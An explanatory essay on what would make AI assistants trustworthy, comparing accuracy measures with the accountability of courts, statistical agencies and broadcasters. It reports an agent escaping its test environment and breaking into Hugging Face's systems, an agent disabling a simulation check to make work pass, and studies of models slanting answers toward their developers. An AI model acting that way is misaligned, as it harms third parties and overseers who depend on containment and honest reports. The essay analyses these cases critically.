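# What would make an AI system trustworthy in the way institutions are

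## Two grounds for trusting a source: being right and being answerable

Most people who use an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, have no way to check much of its output, and the same is true when they deal with courts, statistical agencies and public broadcasters. The two broad grounds for trusting such a source are that it is usually right and that someone has to answer for it when it is wrong. Developers and researchers judge AI assistants mostly on the first ground, while the older institutions rely heavily on the second.

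On 4 December 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the country had lost 6,000 jobs in November. In the same release, the agency took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Suppose someone who reads this news also asks an AI assistant how many people work in call centres in Ohio, and gets a number. They can't check either figure, because they have no way to survey employers. But if the agency's figure is wrong, it stays on record under the agency's name, and the agency revises it where everyone who relied on it can see. A wrong number from the assistant usually stays in one person's chat history, where nobody else sees it and nobody corrects it, and the next person to ask may get a different number.

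The agency's figure also gives people who disagree the same number to argue from. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) records analysts' reactions to the November report, which ranged from celebratory to alarmed. One economist called it "Awesomely strong".

*Accuracy-based trust* is reliance on a source because people have measured its outputs and found them mostly correct. *Institutional trust* is reliance on a source because rules, oversight and consequences make it answer for what it does. Philosophers have written mainly about trust between people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists trust in institutions as another variety. In practice, trust in people and trust in institutions are hard to separate. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that people rarely trust an isolated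 individual. A patient who lets an unknown surgeon operate is relying on a hospital, a licensing body and the possibility of a lawsuit.

The two grounds also overlap. Outsiders can measure the accuracy of an agency's forecasts, and a user who relies on an assistant's published test score also relies on whoever ran the test.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Either kind of trust can be a mistake. A source is trustworthy if it deserves trust, but other people decide whether to trust it. In her March 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave an example of misplaced trust and one of misplaced distrust. Supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents in Britain and Germany turned down the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles. O'Neill concluded that more trust is a poor goal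 in itself, and that people need evidence that lets them place it well.

That evidence can concern the output or the people behind it, and statisticians have long kept the two separate. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) has one principle for the quality of data and methods and another for the trustworthiness of the people and organisations that produce them. An office could calculate an excellent figure and then sit on it because a minister disliked it, and under the code that would be a failure of trustworthiness with nothing wrong in the quality. (The statisticians use "trustworthiness" more narrowly than O'Neill does. For O'Neill, incompetence counts against it too.)

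As written, technical standards for AI also define trustworthiness as more than correct output. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats reliability, meaning that a system keeps working as intended, as only one part of trustworthiness. It cites a 2022 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way" and includes accountability in its list of properties.

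### How testers measure accuracy

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The score is the share the system gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. The two may not add up to 100%, because a system can decline to answer. If it gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, its error rate is 20% of all the questions but 22% of those it attempted.

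Scores depend on the questions as much as on the system. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. The models were right 79% of the time overall, but only 58.6% of the time on logic problems from the US law school entrance test.

A user also can't tell from a score which answers are wrong. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, is meant to help with that. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 multiple-choice questions and get 70 right. The first states 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% confidence in the other 50, of which 25 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its user knows which half to double-check. The second states 90% confidence in every answer, so it is overconfident by 20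 percentage points, and nothing in its answers shows which 30 are wrong.

Testers often use the Brier score here. It is the average of (p − y)² over all the answers, where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first assistant scores 0.17 and the second 0.25. Although the second assistant is right 70% of the time, its score is worse than the 0.1875 that someone would expect to get by guessing blindly among four options and honestly stating 25% confidence each time.

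Real models do this too. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, and five of them scored worse than 0.1875, some despite reasonable accuracy. The paper also stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that finding is thin. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the one ranked first for calibration, Claude Opus 4.6, have the same Brier score to three decimal places, 0.103. (The Brier score also rewards accuracy as such, so it is not a pure measure of calibration.)

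Michael and colleagues also found that models were overconfident on average, with 88% stated confidence and 79% accuracy. The overconfidence was worst on hard questions. When models were asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, from little more than the person's sex and a minimum age, their average confidence was 34.2% and their true chance of success was 9.6%. On easy questions, they tended to be underconfident. Users who rely on stated confidence will therefore get the least warning on the questions where errors are most common.

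Newer models may well be better calibrated, which would be useful. But even a perfectly calibrated assistant is wrong one time in ten when it is 90% confident, and calibration does nothing for the person who acted on the wrong answer. That person may never find out about the error, and has nobody to take it to if they do.

### What institutions add

Four features of institutions bear on that person's problem. *Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This is close to Mark Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a frank post about its product's mistake has explained itself, but it is not accountable in Bovens's sense if nobody can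 question the post or act on it.

A *track record* is a public, checkable history of what a source said and how it turned out. *Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to challenge what a source has decided or said. One way to do this is an *appeal*, a request for review by someone who can change the decision or answer. A *check on power* is an arrangement that lets one body limit, overrule or expose another.

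Courts rely heavily on appeal to make judges answerable. The losing side can take a ruling to other, independent judges, and the Judiciary of England and Wales' *The right to appeal* describes this as the most obvious way in which individual judges are accountable. Appeals also help people beyond the litigant, because higher courts correct errors in public and give guidance for later cases. In 2011 claimants started 1,553,983 civil cases, but the civil division of the Court of Appeal received only 1,269 appeals. The right to appeal presumably also influences judges whose rulings are never appealed, because they write their reasons knowing that someone might appeal.

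A court's track record consists of open hearings and published decisions, which the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial accountability and independence* describes as accountability to the public. Many overturned rulings don't necessarily mean a judge is unreliable, because the judge may hear harder cases or may have followed a precedent that a higher court later discarded.

Courts differ most from other bodies in the consequences their members face when held to account. *The principles of judicial accountability*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, distinguishes "sacrificial" accountability, in which a person who fails loses their job, from "explanatory" accountability, in which they have to give reasons. Judges mostly face the explanatory kind, because anyone who could sack a judge over a ruling could also influence the ruling. Until 2000, temporary judges in Scotland's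 criminal courts served for twelve months at a time, and renewal was effectively up to the Lord Advocate, the minister in charge of prosecutions. In *Starrs v Ruxton* (1999), the Scottish courts recognised the risk that such judges would favour the prosecution. Independence protects a source's judgments from those who would gain by changing them, so it limits who may hold the source to account and for what.

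A statistical agency's strength is its track record; it has no appeals process like a court's. The UK Statistics Authority requires official statisticians to publish a calendar of releases twelve months ahead, list everyone who sees the figures early, and be open about the nature and scale of any correction. The calendar makes it harder for a minister to hold back a bad number, because everyone would know that a scheduled release had been missed.

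The authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, provides the check. Its *What we do* explains that it is independent of ministers and separate from the producers of statistics. It can take away a statistic's accreditation, and the producer must then tell users. Its *Ensuring Public Accountability* says producers have a duty to explain their methods, take questions, and "make good" where the figures need improving. The nearest thing to an appeal is that any member of the public can raise a concern with the regulator. Its *Guidance on the Standards for the Public Use of Statistics* (2025) describes how it investigates concerns about the use of statistics and publishes a yearly review of its cases.

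A viewer with a complaint about the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, normally complains to the BBC first, through up to three stages, and can then go to Ofcom, the communications regulator (Ofcom, 2017, last updated November 2026). Ofcom publishes its findings, keeps them on the BBC's compliance record and can impose a fine for serious or repeated breaches.

Until recently, Ofcom saw only the complaints that people pursued to the end of this complaints process. A December 2025 amendment to the BBC's agreement with the government partly closed that gap. Under a protocol that Ofcom (2026) published in July, the regulator draws a random sample, 25% in the first year, of the complaints that the BBC closed at its final stage and that nobody took further. People who give up on a complaint are sometimes right, and without such a sample a regulator has little chance of learning how often.

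Courts, agencies and broadcasters are useful comparisons because assistants now do some of the work of each. Courts make decisions about people, and an employer may use an assistant to sort job applications. Agencies publish figures and broadcasters report news, and people ask assistants for both. The comparisons are loose, though. Unlike an assistant's answer, a court's ruling binds the parties. An agency gives everyone the same number, and a broadcaster makes its mistakes in front of an audience that can complain about them. An assistant's answers are mostly private, so someone would have to compile a public record of them.

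### What research on trustworthy AI has measured

Researchers have paid less attention to such arrangements than to the systems themselves. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the papers of AIES and FAccT, two major academic conferences on AI ethics. They screened 235 articles that contained the word "trustworthiness" and analysed the 43 that engaged with it substantively. They conclude that the field treats trustworthiness mostly as a set of technical attributes and neglects regulation, corporate governance and market incentives.

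By the reviewers' own counts, the neglect is slightly less severe. Accountability comes up in 12 of the 43 papers, as often as explainability, while reliability comes up in only 3. Twelve papers look at the institutions that develop AI. But a paper can list accountability among the desirable properties of a system without asking who could hold the developer to account, and the reviewers found little work on that question. Both conferences draw lawyers and social scientists, so the neglect is probably worse in the rest of computer science.

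Of the 43 papers in the review, 34 had no explicit procedure for verifying or validating their claims about trustworthiness. Of the nine that did, five relied on surveys. Mehrotra and colleagues object that the field confuses measuring users' trust, which is a psychological state, with measuring the properties that would justify that trust.

The larger question is whether accountability, a track record, a way to appeal and checks on power would make AI assistants more deserving of trust, and whether developers and governments should therefore build them in. The same confusion between being trusted and deserving trust could spoil the answer. Evidence about what people trust is easy to collect. O'Neill cited a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. The poll measured attitudes, so its results would have been the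 same even if respondents had been badly wrong about both professions. Evidence about who deserves trust is much harder to get, partly because the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness.

On O'Neill's account, accountability serves two purposes. It gives the people under scrutiny a reason to behave well, and it gives outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. It can serve one purpose and fail at the other. Medical consent forms hold doctors to a strict standard, but few patients can understand them, so a perfectly trustworthy doctor may end up less trusted. O'Neill also observed that public trust had generally fallen during the decades when accountability grew more elaborate. This is only a correlation, and much else changed in those years, but it gives some reason to doubt that more oversight produces more trust.

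If people in an experiment prefer an assistant with an appeal button, that is evidence about their trust in it. They might prefer it just as much if the button did nothing, so to learn whether the button makes the assistant more trustworthy, someone would have to count the wrong answers that appeals correct.

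## Philosophical arguments about whether an AI system can be trusted

Many philosophers think an AI system is not the kind of thing that can deserve trust. On their view, people can rely on an AI assistant as they rely on a lift, but only the people and organisations behind it can be trustworthy.

The European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the phrase has since spread into legislation. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI* (2024), points out that the EU's framework never defines trust. Freiman, in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022), recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, dismissed the idea as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy.

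### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers who argue that AI systems cannot be trusted usually start by separating trust from reliance. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) describes a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine and come back at seven every Monday for a month. The thief relies on her to do the same next Monday, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. A patient who has seen the same doctor for 15 years relies on a pattern too, but also trusts the doctor.

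In a 1986 essay that shaped much of the later debate, Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards you, which is more than relying on their habits or fear. The difference shows when things go wrong. A friend who gives away a secret betrays the person who confided in them, rather than just disappointing them as a broken lift would.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this to AI. Someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that the person will do it, believes the person is competent, and is vulnerable if the person fails. AI systems can meet all of these conditions. But most philosophers add that betrayal must be possible and that the trusted party must act from the right kind of motive. For some, like Baier, the motive is goodwill. For others it is a commitment to do what one ought to do, and only someone whom others can hold responsible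 is capable of that. Ryan argues that an AI system has no goodwill, because it feels nothing, and that it cannot bear responsibility. The result is a dilemma:

1. Either trust requires something beyond reliability, such as goodwill or moral responsibility, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, AI systems cannot deserve trust, because they have neither.
3. If it doesn't, calling a system trustworthy adds nothing to calling it reliable or, for a system that answers questions, accurate.
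4. So "trustworthy AI" is either a mistake or a redundant label.

Ryan accepts the argument and recommends saying "reliable AI" instead. *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) treats escaping the dilemma as one of the main tasks for any theory of trustworthy AI.

The claim about goodwill is the weaker part of Ryan's case. Ryan was writing about systems built for a single task, and describes their apparent emotions as programmed responses. That description fits a present-day assistant less well, since its developer trains it on text and doesn't write its responses in advance. It is an open question whether such a system could have anything like a motive. Ryan's claim about responsibility is stronger. Hatherley notes that if an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will seek to hold the designers, the doctor or the hospital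 responsible, and blaming the system would seem misguided.

Some philosophers reject this approach as too narrow. Freiman reports that Braun, Bleher and Hummel offer prostheses, guide dogs and institutions as examples of non-humans that people trust. The prosthesis is unconvincing because its owner may only be relying on it, and a guide dog arguably does have goodwill. Institutions are the serious counterexample, because people feel betrayed by courts even though a court has no feelings.

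Ryan rejects trust in AI but allows for trust in organisations, which leaves room for trust in an AI's developer. In one of Ryan's examples, people who use the auction site eBay rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company, which is supposed to protect them from scams. Philosophers disagree about whether trust in an organisation is really trust in the individuals who work there.

### Accuracy first in medicine

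The best case for caring mainly about accuracy comes from medicine. Critics had objected that the most accurate diagnostic systems are black boxes, so nobody can say why they reach a given answer. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London replied that much of medicine is a black box too. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. Relying on explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer returns, and clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

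London concluded that careful testing is a better guide than explanation where doctors know little about causes. If an opaque system misses 5 of every 100 tumours and an explainable one misses 10, a hospital that picks the explainable system will miss five more tumours per 100, and it should be able to say what the patients who have them get in return.

Hatherley quotes London's remark that anyone who wants to secure trust must make accuracy a central concern, and objects that accuracy isn't sufficient for trust. Hatherley draws on Russell Hardin's view that to trust people is to believe they take your interests into account because the interests are yours. Hardin wrote that he wouldn't trust a fully programmed automaton, even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. Trusting a doctor also places an obligation on the doctor, and an AI system cannot have obligations.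 Hatherley worries that if AI systems outperform doctors, doctors ought to defer to them, and patients will then depend on systems that have no obligations to them.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. London was recommending a way to choose tools, and Hatherley was describing what patients lose when doctors defer to them. Hatherley's argument doesn't show that a patient is better off with a less accurate diagnosis. Most people with a suspected tumour would presumably choose the more accurate system and accept a weaker relationship with their doctor. But London's position also depends on institutions, because London wanted regulators to restrict each system to tasks on which it had proved accurate in testing, and patients can't do that testing themselves.

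Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard later answered the charge that favouring explainable systems is a "lethal prejudice" in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), arguing that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes. This is a fair point about adoption, since an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it, but it doesn't show that the preference is a good one.

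Hatherley's 2020 paper deals only with trust between persons, and a footnote excludes trust in hospitals and the medical profession. But a patient diagnosed by a machine needs that kind of trust more than before.

### Trust in the institution around the system

The philosopher Katherine Hawley proposed an account of trust that doesn't require goodwill. As De Proost and Pozzi (2024) explain it in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it. If they have no commitment, neither attitude fits. Hawley's example is a colleague who often brings too much lunch and gives away the leftovers. You may come to count on the food, but she doesn't betray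 you if she eats it all one day. A commitment can be an explicit promise or come with a role, such as being a parent.

Hawley meant her account for individuals. She thought that people could criticise and improve institutions without separating trustworthiness from reliability. De Proost and Pozzi nevertheless apply the account to hospitals, and it also fits developers quite naturally, because outsiders can look up what a company has promised. If a developer promises that advertisers cannot influence its assistant's answers, and they do, its users have a clear grievance. If it has promised nothing about tax advice, a user who gets one bad answer after a year of good ones seems to have no such grievance, like the colleague who went without lunch.

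The account's weakness is that a developer could try to avoid distrust by promising very little. But some commitments come with a role, which limits this tactic. For example, a company that sells its assistant as a tax adviser has plausibly taken on an adviser's commitments, whatever its terms of service say.

Purves and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by treating an AI system as part of the institution that uses it. On their account, a trustworthy system is competent at its assigned task, responds to the morally relevant facts of the setting, and comes with public evidence of both. A system can meet these conditions without being a full moral agent. The conditions exclude mere tools such as thermometers, which respond to temperature but not to anything morally important.

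The account covers only systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment, such as decisions about parole or bank loans. A parole model that predicted reoffending accurately but counted a prisoner's poor neighbourhood against them would be competent without being responsive.

Whether the account applies to assistants depends on what people use them for. An employer who has an assistant sort job applications is deciding who qualifies for an interview, so the account applies directly. Someone who asks how many people work in call centres in Ohio isn't deciding anything about anyone, so moral responsiveness matters little. The case is harder when someone asks an assistant whether they are entitled to a disability benefit. The assistant doesn't decide the claim, but if it wrongly tells them no, they may never apply, and they lose the money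 just as they would if an official had turned them down. It is hard to see why moral responsiveness should matter when an official decides the claim but not when an assistant answers the question.

Two of the requirements become harder to meet, though. An assistant has no single assigned task and may be good at translation but poor at benefits law, so its developer would have to show that it is competent at each task. The assistant may also not know the morally relevant facts, such as whether the person asking is ill or about to miss a deadline.

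Even where the account fits, it seems to require less than institutional trust does. Purves and colleagues explain the value of accountability through competence, responsiveness and evidence, and don't make it a separate requirement. A system could apparently meet all three conditions even if the people it harmed couldn't challenge it and nobody faced consequences for its errors.

Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that public trust in AI depends on enforcement. They say that ordinary people can't assess individual AI systems and often don't know when they are dealing with one. The public can therefore only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that organisations must follow and the means of enforcing them, which they distinguish from trust in the companies. They compare this to trust in a profession such as medicine, where a white coat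 identifies a doctor and visible sanctions show that the profession's standards are enforced. For AI, they want expert auditors with the authority to remove harmful systems, working from documents that developers supply and a body of earlier rulings similar to case law.

Knowles and Richards also think that explaining to the public how a model works would not increase trust and might reduce it, because explanations imply that people have to check the model for themselves. They give no data for this prediction. They still want members of the public to be able to challenge AI systems, including in court.

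Their argument only partly applies to AI assistants. Someone who opens ChatGPT knows that it is AI and can switch to a rival. Trusting the regulatory system as a whole won't help that person judge which assistant is better. At most, it gives them reason to believe that every assistant on the market meets some minimum standard, which is roughly what diners want to know about restaurants.

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier uses restaurants to explain what he calls social trust. Diners don't know the cooks, so they depend on the health codes that the cooks work under. Social trust rests on laws and on technologies that make strangers behave predictably. It can therefore cover far more people than interpersonal trust, which rests on morals and reputation and works between people who know each other. A delivery service, for example, can take packages across town for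 many more people than a friend could.

Schneier worries that AI assistants talk like friends although they are services. An assistant may recommend a hotel because it is the best choice or because the hotel paid the developer, and a friendly manner makes the user less likely to wonder which. He wants governments to regulate developers, and suggests that developers owe users the kind of legal duty that doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients.

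Schneier says that social trust is no more than reliability and predictability. But whether a source is trustworthy also depends on why it is reliable. Two restaurants may have equally clean records, one because its present cook is careful and the other because an inspector would close it if it were dirty. If both cooks leave, only the inspector gives diners a reason to expect a clean kitchen next week. An assistant's test scores are like the careful cook's record. They measure one version of the assistant on one set of questions, and the developer may replace that version within months. Oversight and penalties, if they work, give the developer a reason to keep the next version accurate.

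This is probably the best answer to the dilemma. It leaves open whether institutional trust counts as trust in Baier's sense, and often it won't. Ryan cites Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. As a judgement of his character, it is surely right to call him reliable but not trustworthy. Still, the women have good reason to expect decent treatment as long as someone enforces the law. Citizens often depend on tax offices and banks in the same way, without knowing anyone's motives.

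### Well-placed trust and useful distrust

Visible enforcement can also win unearned trust. A regulator that issues certificates after cursory checks might still reassure the public. O'Neill argues that people should aim for well-placed trust, not simply more trust, and this applies to regulators as much as to the companies they oversee.

O'Neill observed in a 2002 book, which Ryan quotes, that competent people with the same evidence should come to agree about how reliable someone is, but may still differ about whether to trust them. Even a developer that publishes excellent evidence should therefore expect some people to withhold trust, and they aren't necessarily being irrational.

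Distrust can be useful. Bareis calls it a potentially healthy watchdog because distrustful citizens may notice badly built systems, empty rhetoric, or companies gaining control of their regulator. De Proost and Pozzi give a medical example. A 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm widely used in US hospitals referred Black patients for extra care at a considerably lower rate than white patients. Asking why Black patients don't trust medical AI treats their attitude as the problem, when the hospitals may have given them good reason to distrust it.

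Distrust also does harm, as Bareis acknowledges. People may reject systems that would have helped them, and a scandal at one company can damage the reputation of others. And distrust protects people only if someone who can act on it learns of it. Knowles and Richards doubt that the market will ensure this, because most people are subject to AI without having chosen it. Assistants are a partial exception, since their users can stop using them. But a user who suspects that an answer is wrong will usually close the window, and the developer may never learn why.

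### Consequences that miss the model

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because its makers can build it so that outsiders can trace who did what and hold those people to account. She rejects the objection that AI is too complex for this, arguing that societies have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are far more inscrutable than any software. She also warns against making AI systems legally responsible for what they do, saying that an AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company". The law deters people because they suffer when they lose money, status or liberty, and nobody knows how to make an AI system suffer from such losses as a person would.

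Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory thinks this leaves a gap. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, published in August 2026, he considers AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Suppose a scientist has to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. One way to make it finish is to switch off the check that reveals the physical error. The scientist knows that doing this could end their career, and that affects their decision. An AI agent with the same task has no career to lose. If it switches off the check, the consequences fall on the company or laboratory that deployed it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch the accountability asymmetry.

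DeBardeleben's real case is from July 2026, when an agent escaped its test environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human directed each step. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue" because the phrase misplaces accountability. OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced attacks, had weakened its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed.

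DeBardeleben considers retraining a model after an incident to be engineering feedback rather than accountability, because the model had nothing at stake when it acted. He also doubts that developers should try to give a model something to lose. A system that cared about its own survival or standing might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

One reply is that autopilots and medical devices also have no career or anything else at stake, and this doesn't worry people because the law can hold the organisations that design and use them responsible. DeBardeleben considers this reply partly right and says that his own argument depends on it. But he argues that liability determines who pays after a failure, while something else has to stop the harmful action at the time. The company's responsibility therefore has to shape what the agent can do before it acts.

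This answer somewhat understates what liability does. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to test its product and limit its powers before releasing it, so the threat of consequences indirectly influences the agent's later actions. Retraining also has an advantage over punishment, because a developer can change every copy of a model it runs, while a hospital that dismisses one careless nurse can only hope that the others take note. And deterrence often fails with humans, as DeBardeleben grants.

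The comparison with autopilots has a different weakness. An autopilot does a narrow job, and its manufacturer can test it in most of the conditions it will meet. A general-purpose agent can complete a task in ways its developer never thought of, which makes it harder for the developer to prevent the harms it will be liable for. The asymmetry therefore matters more as assistants gain the power to act. DeBardeleben says the difference may be negligible for a system that only summarises documents.

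Liability also works only when someone notices the harm and can trace it to its source. Bryson wrote in 2018 that after every death caused by a driverless car, the world had learned within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. A crash is hard to miss, and investigators have the car's records. When an AI assistant wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, there may be no sign of the error, and the person who loses the money may not suspect it.

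## What a track record, an audit and a penalty can establish

A systematic check can find errors that the people harmed by them never notice. If an auditor checks a thousand randomly chosen answers from an assistant about benefits against the law and finds no serious error, simple arithmetic can estimate how high the assistant's rate of serious errors could plausibly be.

### Clean records and rare errors

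If the true rate of serious errors is p and the checks are independent, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the error rate, since at any higher rate a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut, known as the rule of three, to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

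A thousand answers without a serious error are therefore consistent with an error rate as high as 0.3%. Over ten million answers, that rate would produce 30,000 serious errors. The true number may be far lower, since 0.3% is only the upper limit. But to lower that limit to one in a million, an auditor would need three million clean checks, each by someone who knows benefits law.

The rule also assumes that the sample resembles what people ask, that the checks are independent and that the checker spots every serious error. Checks can easily fail to be independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) words most test questions in six ways and treats the six answers as a group because they are correlated. In the extreme case, where a model that gets one wording right gets all six right, a thousand clean answers amount to only about 167 independent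 checks, and the ceiling rises to 1.8%.

The checker can also make mistakes, especially when one AI model grades another. If the grader misses half of the serious errors, a thousand answers with none flagged are still consistent with a serious error rate of 0.6%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes that people label a small set of answers, so that testers can estimate how often the AI grader is wrong and adjust the pass mark.

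The rule of three also leaves out whatever the auditor knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using that knowledge and warns that cautious upper bounds can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a benefits office that treated the 0.3% upper bound as the assistant's expected error rate might send people to human advisers who are wrong more often than the assistant.

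Trust based on accuracy can be justified where errors are common enough for an audit to find them. An audit of realistic size can't establish much about rare, serious errors, and a way for users to report errors may reveal more. If there were 30,000 errors and only 1% of the people affected noticed and complained, the developer would receive 300 reports of a problem that its audit had missed.

### Errors in the owner's favour

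An assistant that is wrong on every question touching its owner's interests and right on everything else would score 98% if such questions made up 2% of the total. An assistant whose errors fall at random on 2% of questions would get the same score. Someone who wants a recipe can treat the two assistants alike, but someone thinking of buying the owner's shares can't, because the first assistant's answers about those shares would be wrong.

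In this example, an auditor could find the pattern by sorting the errors by subject. Real slant can be harder to find because a slanted answer needn't be false. It may leave out a criticism or state a probability that is slightly too low, and a tester who marks answers as right or wrong could well mark it right.

Researchers look for this kind of slant by changing one detail of a question and asking it many times. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and varied which AI company the user was thinking of investing in. Some models gave lower probabilities when the company was their own developer. The paper estimates the share of biased answers as (f₁ − f₀)/(1 − f₀), where f₁ is the share of answers that favour the developer when the user names it, and f₀ is the share that would do so anyway. If f₀ is 50%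 and f₁ is 60%, then 20% of the answers are biased. The formula assumes that a biased answer always favours the developer. Even then, nobody can tell which answers are biased, so a user who reads one answer carefully has little chance of catching the bias.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, reached a similar conclusion from 21 models' discussions of 206 negative news stories about AI companies. Models from four of the seven developers were easier on their own maker, and the researchers say that detecting this takes a fairly large statistical test. Averaging can also hide changes over time. In a preliminary run, Kaplan retrained models on harmful advice, and their overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same although two had clearly shifted.

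A high average score therefore supports trust mainly on questions where the source has nothing at stake. On other questions, users need either separate measurements or some assurance that the owner can't influence the answers, which independence is meant to provide. Measurement and independence work best together, because a developer that writes its own test has little reason to include the 2% of questions where it has something at stake.

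### A thousand people with the same adviser

Suppose a thousand people each ask a different human adviser the same question, and each adviser independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. On average 20 people get a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. If they all instead ask one model that has the same 2% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 20, but there is a 98% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 2% chance that everybody does.

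In practice, errors are only partly correlated, because assistants vary their answers and people word their questions differently. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + 999ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. A correlation of 0.1 raises it from 4.4 to about 44.

Consulting different assistants gives people limited protection because the assistants often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so improving accuracy may not fix this.

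Shared errors also make majority votes less useful. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 95% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison probably overstates how alike the models are, because the human figures come from different questions, and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they forecast independently.

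Reliance on one system also has advantages. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate its dangers. In hiring, they point out, a shared algorithm leaves no more people jobless than a variety of algorithms would, because the number of jobs is the same. That argument doesn't apply to advice about benefits, where one shared error could leave every eligible person who asks without them. They also argue that faults may be easier to detect and remove when all the outcomes depend on a single algorithm. This does apply to advice, because a developer can correct one model for everybody, while a thousand human advisers would have to be corrected separately.

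Someone still has to find the error, and the people who have already acted on it need to hear about the correction. An accuracy score doesn't help with this, since the expected number of errors is 20 either way. Statistical agencies deal with the problem by revising their figures in public. A complaints process for an assistant would also need a reviewer who makes different mistakes from the assistant, because a second model may repeat the assistant's errors.

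### New versions and recognised tests

Suppose the assistant that passed a thousand checks gets an update. If the update could have changed anything, the old record sets no limit on the new version's error rate. A hundred new checks without an error would set a limit of 3%, ten times the old one. The auditor can add the old checks to the new ones only by assuming that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

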